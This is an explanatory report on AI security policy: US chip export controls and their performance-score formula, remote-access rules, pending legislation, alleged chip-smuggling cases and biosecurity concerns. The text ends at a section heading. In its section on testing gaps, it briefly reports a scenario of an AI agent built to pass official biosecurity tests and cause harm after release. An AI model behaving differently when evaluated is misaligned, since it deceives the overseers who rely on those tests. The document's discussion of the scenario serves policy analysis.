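# How governments secure AI chips and AI models and guard against the biological misuse of AI

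## What is being protected, and against what?

Governments now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Most of their policies concern who can get the specialised chips that AI models run on, who might steal those models or tamper with them, and whether AI makes it easier to produce a biological weapon. The United States has most of these policies, partly because American companies design most of the chips and build many of the leading models. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have their own rules.

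### From the chip factory to the DNA supplier

Chip production begins with the machines that make the chips. The most demanding of these print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds all of the most advanced ones. The United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many steps of chipmaking, according to the White House's AI strategy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. These countries restrict exports of the major machines, but not of many of the sub-systems inside them.

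An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run large AI models. GPUs suit this work because they do many simple multiplications at once, and most of a large model's computation is multiplication. A chip is a physical object with an owner and a location, so customs officers can in principle intercept it.

Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and networking that let them work together. An engineer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, which policymakers call remote access. No chips cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

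Training a model also takes software and data. Much of the software comes from open-source projects that outsiders contribute to, and the data may be text, images or, for biology, protein and DNA sequences. For each example, the training program measures how wrong the model's output is and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error slightly. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own chips without the developer knowing.

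That file is small relative to its value. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, has 40 billion of these numbers and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's commentary *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. At two bytes per number, a common format, the file would be 80 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The leading general-purpose models are bigger, but copying them also costs almost nothing compared with training them.

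Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The White House favours such models because startups and universities can use them without depending on one supplier, and because businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. Many national security specialists worry that open models help American adversaries catch up, as the law firm Steptoe noted in its reading of the plan. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

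With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the customer's account.

Biological misuse involves an additional step. A model can produce advice or a genetic sequence, but someone has to turn the sequence into molecules in a laboratory, often with DNA bought from a company that makes it to order. That company can check the order and the customer before making the DNA. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) officially defines the "AI technology stack" as running from chips through data and models to applications. This definition leaves out DNA suppliers, although the same administration's 2025 plan treats DNA orders as part of the AI problem.

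### Four threats

*Diversion* means moving a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. For example, a trading company in an unrestricted country might buy servers full of AI chips, declare that they are for its own data centre, and then ship them to China.

*Theft* of a model can be as simple as an employee copying the weights before leaving for a competitor. President Joe Biden's administration warned in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, that rival states have collected American scientific work through research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. A developer can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A customer who sends enough questions and keeps the answers can recover part of what the original developer paid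 for.

*Tampering* happens before a component reaches its user. For instance, someone might hide code in a software library that AI companies install, and so gain access to every system built with it.

*Misuse* can happen without theft or tampering, as when a paying customer asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. Hopkins argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt this, whereas some models built for biology could also increase the harm a weapon does. This distinction is fading because chatbots can now operate the biological models.

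A remedy for one of these threats does little against the others. Even if no AI chip ever again reached a forbidden buyer, a spy could still copy a model's weights and run them on chips bought years ago or rented abroad, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Preventing the theft of weights would not stop the customer with the virus, who needs only an account. If the developer has published the weights, neither preventing theft nor closing accounts helps, because anyone can download them.

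Testing has similar gaps. A government laboratory can establish that a model gives no useful help with a virus, but this doesn't show where the chips went. The laboratory may even miss tampering. Hopkins imagines a hostile state building an AI agent that gives the right answers during official biosecurity tests and does harm after release. Screening DNA orders catches a dangerous sequence whether or not AI helped design it, but it does not stop a cyberattack.

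Chip controls also reduce what a country gains from stealing a model's weights or distilling the model, because the country needs chips to distill a model and to serve one to millions of users. They do much less to stop a small group that wants to run one model a few times, which is the case that worries biosecurity specialists.

### The instruments and who holds them

The instruments differ mostly in who must obey them. An export licence is government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. A company that exports them without a licence risks civil and criminal penalties, so the requirement binds private firms directly, but only for what they export.

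A condition on public funding binds only those who take the money. A university with a federal research grant may have to buy its DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, while a company that takes no grants can ignore the rule. Even recipients may not comply. Steptoe noted that researchers at institutions with federal health funding do not always follow the existing safety rules for genetic research.

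The US government uses procurement rules to impose security requirements on AI suppliers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told national security agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no supplier or adversary could disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that repeatedly violate the policy can lose their contracts.

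Technical standards describe good practice, such as how to guard a data centre, but they are voluntary unless a law, contract or grant requires them. Testing means probing a model to find out what it can do, for example in hacking or weapons design. In the United States, AI developers submit to government tests voluntarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. Laws can make any of these measures compulsory. The EU has such a law for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act.

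| Body | Where it sits | What it does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | US Commerce Department | Decides on export licences; polices risky foreign technology in American supply chains | Companies, with penalties |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US Commerce Department | Writes standards and guidelines | Nobody directly |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST | Tests AI models with their developers' agreement | Nobody |
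| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian government networks; advises operators of critical infrastructure | Civilian federal agencies |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | White House | Coordinates science policy, including DNA screening | Grant recipients, through the agencies that fund them |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British government | Tests models and publishes research | Nobody |
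| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Model developers |

CAISI is weaker than its prominence in policy documents suggests. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics shape the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring more money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a September 2026 order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes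 the order. The 2025 documents use the older name.

### How these became stated priorities

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, he required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. He also made DNA screening a condition of federal research money and asked for a separate memorandum on national security.

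That memorandum followed in October 2024. In it, Biden told intelligence officials to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, became the main contact for developers and had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. These tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and other dangers. The National Security Agency (NSA) took on classified tests of hacking ability, and the Department of Energy took on classified tests of nuclear risk.

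Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A further order, excerpted in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed officials to review everything done under the 2023 order and write an action plan. That plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025 and contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).

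Most of the plan is about growth through data centres, energy, and lighter regulation, but its security passages, in AGORA's copy, touch on all four threats. To counter diversion, the White House wanted the Commerce Department to explore chips that can verify their own location and to work with intelligence officials on finding smuggled ones. It also wanted closer work with AI companies against hackers and insiders, and "secure-by-design" systems, built from the start to withstand poisoned data and other malicious inputs. CAISI was to evaluate leading American models for weapons and cyber risks and look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. For biology, the plan keeps the funding condition on DNA screening and adds enforcement, where earlier policy relied on voluntary attestation.

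Much of Biden's security agenda therefore outlived the order that launched it. Steptoe observed that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", although it includes many of the field's concerns. The larger change was in trade, where the White House now wanted to sell complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American alliance. Steptoe warned that new export rules backed by penalties could hinder those sales.

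Two further directives came in June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets them as a turn towards caution after a year in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. One replaced Biden's memorandum and required defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their models, including from distillation. The other, Executive Order 14409, put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new scheme for examining models with advanced hacking abilities. The Commerce Department, which had led under Biden, became one of several bodies they had to consult.

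### What a president can order, and what needs Congress

The Action Plan's measures are recommendations, which take effect only when an agency with the legal power acts on them. BIS can already write new export rules without waiting for Congress, so Steptoe expected it to issue binding measures relatively quickly. The Commerce Department could also restrict foreign equipment in American data centres under existing rules, but CAISI cannot issue regulations.

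An executive order binds federal agencies but gives them no powers over companies beyond those already in law. For example, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A separate clause rules out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing. The closing clauses, which are standard, limit agencies to what existing law allows and to the money Congress has provided. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026, but the public still could not read it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

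Presidential orders are also easy to undo, as Biden's order and memorandum show, so anything meant to outlast a presidency has to go through Congress. So does anything that needs new money or new powers over private companies. Even a shared database where DNA suppliers could report suspicious orders would probably need congressional funding, according to Hopkins. Requiring every supplier to screen every customer, or every developer to submit to tests, would almost certainly take a statute.

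The administration has shown little interest in such statutes. When it announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check on them. Pressure for legislation now comes partly from the technology sector. The coalition Chamber of Progress wants the next Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027.

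## How do export controls on AI chips work, and do they achieve their aim?

The United States bases its export controls on AI chips on a score that anyone can calculate from a chip's data sheet. If a chip scores above a certain threshold, a company needs a licence from BIS to send it to China. For most of the time since 2022, BIS has reviewed applications for the best chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses them unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. The controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run the most advanced models, for military or civilian ends, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

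### How the rule scores a chip

AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry's text as of February 2025. The score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically do. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula's 2 × MacTOPS is the trillions of operations per second on the data sheet.

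Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels this advantage. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Manufacturers advertise speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS ignores these speeds.

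The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. A chip for data centres needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

BIS divides these chips into a stricter and a milder tier, which matters mainly for sales to other countries. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt below 4,800.

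The density test makes it harder to avoid the first threshold by selling a big processor in pieces. If Nvidia cut an H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, into eight equal parts, each would score only 1,978 but have the same density as the whole chip, about 19, so all eight would still need licences. Ten parts would score 1,582 each and need no licences, but the buyer would have to wire all ten together to do the work of one H100.

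The table shows the scores of five chips. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The others follow from the manufacturer's published speeds. The last column also refers to 21,000, the limit BIS set in January 2026 for chips it might license to China.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Where it falls |
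|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | 2,368 | Just below 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 989 | 15,824 | More than three times 4,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Below 21,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Just below 21,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | 36,000 | Far above 21,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. To avoid needing a licence, a chip with a TPP above 1,600 must also have a density below 3.2. Nvidia met this limit by using the same large piece of silicon as in the H100, about 814 square millimetres, and disabling much of its processing capacity, which gave a density of about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). The same performance on 700 square millimetres would have given a density of about 3.4 and required a licence, so the rule gave Nvidia an incentive to waste silicon.

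TPP measures arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so it can understate how well a chip runs models. When a model answers a user, the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The H20's TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's, but its memory is somewhat faster, so it was a poor chip for training large models but a good one for running them.

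### From the H800 to the H200

The first version of the test appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages that October. The rule controlled a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection makes each of them less useful. The rule also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China.

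Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic performance for AI but had a slower connection between chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips to make up for part of the lost speed. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October 2023, had replaced the connection-speed test with simpler criteria based on performance and density. The H800 now needed a licence, so Nvidia developed the H20.

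Exporters can use a published threshold to check whether a chip is restricted, but chip designers can also use it to design chips that fall just under the limit. Even so, the second round of controls reduced the performance available to Chinese buyers far more than the first. The H800, designed to comply with the first round, nearly matched the H100, while the H20, designed for the second, had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

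The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. One dealt with foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know how fast the finished chip will be, so a Chinese designer could order a powerful processor and describe it as something harmless. The foundry must now presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor. It can overcome this presumption if a designer that BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance score, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

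The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended chip licensing worldwide and created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different terms. Chip companies protested, as did several U.S. partner countries outside the top tier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster noted that exporters were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance.

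US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for these sales. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China the H200 and MI325X for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory limit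 addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed. Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, exceed both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to them.

Exporters qualify for case-by-case review only if they meet a long list of conditions. The seller must show that the United States has enough of the chips and that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. For each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, or a sample of its chips, in the United States. The buyer cannot be a military user or give one access over the internet, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips,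 it must promise not to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users.

Much of this depends on promises from companies that want the sale to go through. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it can hardly observe from Washington who logs in to a data centre in Shanghai. The cap is also fairly loose, because it applies to each product separately, giving Nvidia and AMD separate allowances, and it rises as American sales grow. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China.

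Oddly, the new policy is also stricter on Chinese companies' use of chips outside China than inside it. A Chinese company can apply for H200s to use in China, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in Thailand.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips located in another country even if it could not lawfully buy them. BIS had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

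Representative Josh Gottheimer said in June 2026 that adversaries could get round the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act, as reported in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

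The administration's own rule, published on 19 November, goes much further. The Treasury and the National Security Council had it written, and it brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency still does not treat renting as an export in itself.

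"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. That many H100s could train Evo 2, the genetic model described earlier, in about three months if they ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, as is common in practice. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, at around 32 million TPP, would have been well over the limit. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one foreign site to train a leading model.

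It will do less to stop companies from renting chips to run models. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if their operators have networked them to work as a single system, but a customer could still rent below the threshold from several unconnected ones. It is difficult to split a training run between unconnected sites, but easy to run a model across them because each user's request can go to a different site.

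The control also covers later changes in use. An operator that bought chips for local customers and then switches to Chinese customers may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm calls some of the government's claims about the legality of those older arrangements contestable, so some may end up in court.

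The November rule also formally repealed most of Biden's worldwide diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. BIS went back to licensing by groups of countries, but it restored part of Biden's system by adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to those groups because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

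### What Congress wants to put into law

BIS can change all of these rules without notice or public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual procedure. This helps officials act quickly against a new workaround, but it also lets a president open the Chinese market within weeks, as Trump did for the H200. Several members of Congress want to make that harder.

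Their first attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before exporting them to China or other adversaries. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Nvidia then led lobbying against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who wrote the act, says its core principles went into the H200 rule. The rule's requirement that sales to China not delay American orders is very close to what Banks had proposed.

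Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a successor, the AI Overwatch Act, in April 2026. As introduced, it would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The Commerce Department would have to make certain certifications and notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence to export other advanced chips to a country of concern. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) announced that the Senate's defence bill would include the act, with the ban lasting 18 months.

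The proposed ban covers Blackwell-class chips, which the administration already refuses to license, so it would not immediately reduce what China can buy. Its main effect would be to prevent the administration from allowing those sales until about the middle of 2028. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators also added language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, and describes the 30-day period as a chance for Congress to block licences.

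That power may be weaker than it sounds. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, compares the bill's oversight to the way Congress reviews arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution against it, because the president can veto the resolution. But under the bill, Congress would at least learn of licences before the chips leave. Lawfare also reports that the White House's AI adviser criticised the bill while national security specialists praised it, and describes the dispute as partly about whether Congress or the president controls export policy.

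The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Servicing matters as much as sales, because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. Faisal writes that an earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but that the version negotiated since would require companies to get American permission instead. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year.

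Both acts are now close to becoming law. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. The next day, The Business Times reported that the House's final version included both acts, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, and that Congress was on course to pass it within days. The president would then have to sign it.

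That text contains a concession to Nvidia as well as a ban. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes a clause that limits shipments of covered chips to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to users in the United States. This closely follows the cap in the H200 rule. If Congress passes the text, China hawks will have made the Blackwell ban harder to reverse but also written into law a formula for selling China other advanced chips.

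### Have the controls slowed China down?

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced chips will decide the AI race, and that the winner will have the stronger military. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a sponsor of the Overwatch Act, called chip sales to China "a sure way to lose that lead" in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). This argument holds only if the controls reduce the number of good chips in Chinese hands, the shortage holds back Chinese models, and weaker models make a military difference. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

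The evidence is strongest for the first. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths that of an H100 and a third that of a B200. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese production has probably grown since, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if his estimate were much too low.

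By the same figures, the 500,000 H200s in the earlier example would give China about three times the combined computing power of 200,000 Ascend 910Cs. In practice, the H200 policy has supplied much less. Lawfare reports that China both approved and restricted imports of the chips, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there.

The behaviour of Chinese buyers also suggests that the shortage is real. Companies have rented chips overseas, and smugglers have found customers for chips that cost more and come without a warranty. Buyers would have little reason to do this if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same numbers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

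The effect on models is much harder to establish. The best Chinese models are only months behind the strongest American ones, so critics reasonably ask what four years of controls have achieved. But for most of that time Chinese developers could buy H800s or H20s, rent better chips abroad, or use ones they had bought before the rules. They could also learn from American models by distillation. The gap could be small because chips matter little, or because they matter a lot and the controls left many ways to get them. It therefore provides little evidence of what a consistently enforced ban would do.

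Comparing the best models also misses part of the controls' effect. A company with too few chips may be able to train one excellent model but not serve it to hundreds of millions of people, or run thousands of copies as automated researchers and programmers. Running models is becoming a more important use of chips, and the H20 was well suited to it. The military benefit of the controls is harder still to judge from public evidence, since many military uses need only a small number of chips.

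Nvidia argues that the controls help its competitors. Huang has long argued for looser rules, saying that Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for Huawei's, and that Huawei will then sell its chips to the rest of the world. Kessler made a related argument for the H200 policy, predicting that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The law firm ArentFox Schiff quotes the statement in its analysis, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

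This argument has some merit, because a ban does give Huawei a protected market. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before October 2022, and it restricted imports of the H200 even after Washington allowed them. Allowing sales cannot keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips if their own government wants them to use Huawei's. For now, Huawei is also limited more by how many chips it can get made than by demand.

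This is also the best argument for the MATCH Act. Banning chips while selling the machines that make them gives China both a reason and the means to replace Nvidia. If the machines are restricted too, China still has a reason to replace Nvidia, but doing so is slower and more expensive. Dutch and Japanese companies bear most of the cost, which may explain why the servicing rules became softer during negotiations.

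The commercial cost to Nvidia has been bearable. Sales in China brought in about $17 billion in the company's financial year to January 2025. Nvidia has since told investors not to expect any revenue from China, yet it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. That is a small fraction of the company's sales, and demand elsewhere has more than replaced the lost sales. Nvidia's opposition to the controls also seems to have weakened. At the December hearing, Banks accused Huang of now supporting a bill that Nvidia had hired dozens of lobbyists to fight.

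Beijing objects that the controls interfere with the market. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that global supply chains result from market forces and companies' own choices, and that "arbitrary disruption" of them "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu also accused the United States of politicising trade and hobbling Chinese companies. The controls do override commercial choices, and companies in third countries lose money because of decisions made in Washington. But the Chinese government overrides the same choices when it tells companies not to buy American chips, so its defence of free trade is not very convincing. Its complaint also doesn't answer the security argument that a military advantage is worth some economic damage.

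A stronger criticism is that Washington has not followed its policy consistently. It restricted sales of the H20 and then allowed them in exchange for a share of the revenue, although the payment does not reduce the security risk. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, because those companies could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. It suspended that rule two months later, after a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Each reversal gave Chinese companies time to stock up and made it harder for allies to justify the costs of following the American lead.

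On the evidence so far, the controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. The November rule and the two acts would close some of the largest legal routes around the controls. As those routes close, illegal ones become more valuable. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

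## Can a chip be made to prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is near a particular place if it holds a secret key and someone times its reply to a message. This method cannot show that the chip is far from a given place, and it does not work on a chip that stays offline. Congress is nonetheless close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips, because smugglers seem to have had little trouble evading the current paperwork and occasional inspections.

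### How many chips reach China illegally?

The published estimates are rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. A month later, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure leaves out sales its reporters could not trace.

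Smuggling matters a good deal if the middle estimate of 140,000 chips is right. If they were all H100s, together they would have nearly 90% of the computing power of the 200,000 chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for the schemes investigators find. The largest became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send American-made AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. The manufacturer shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China.

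Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. A server with eight AI chips cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000 at the time, so this would be about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The department does not say how much of the remaining $2 billion went to China.

The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of non-working replica servers. They put some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

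These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies one of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, as a senior vice president and board member of the server maker. The company is not a defendant, and the indictment describes its compliance team as a target of the deception.

Six days later, prosecutors announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says the alleged plot involved 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, far too much for one chip but about right for an eight-chip server, so the true number of chips may be several times higher.

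In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside. He blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

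Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators were unconvinced and asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also pressed him on how many chips had gone astray (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

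Huang's admission carries some weight because it went against his earlier position and his company's interest. But it does not indicate whether the figure is closer to 10,000 chips a year or several hundred thousand.

BIS has very few staff to track chips through many companies and countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says this has made a crackdown on smuggling "almost impossible". That difficulty is the main argument for having the chips report their own location.

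### What the Chip Security Act would require

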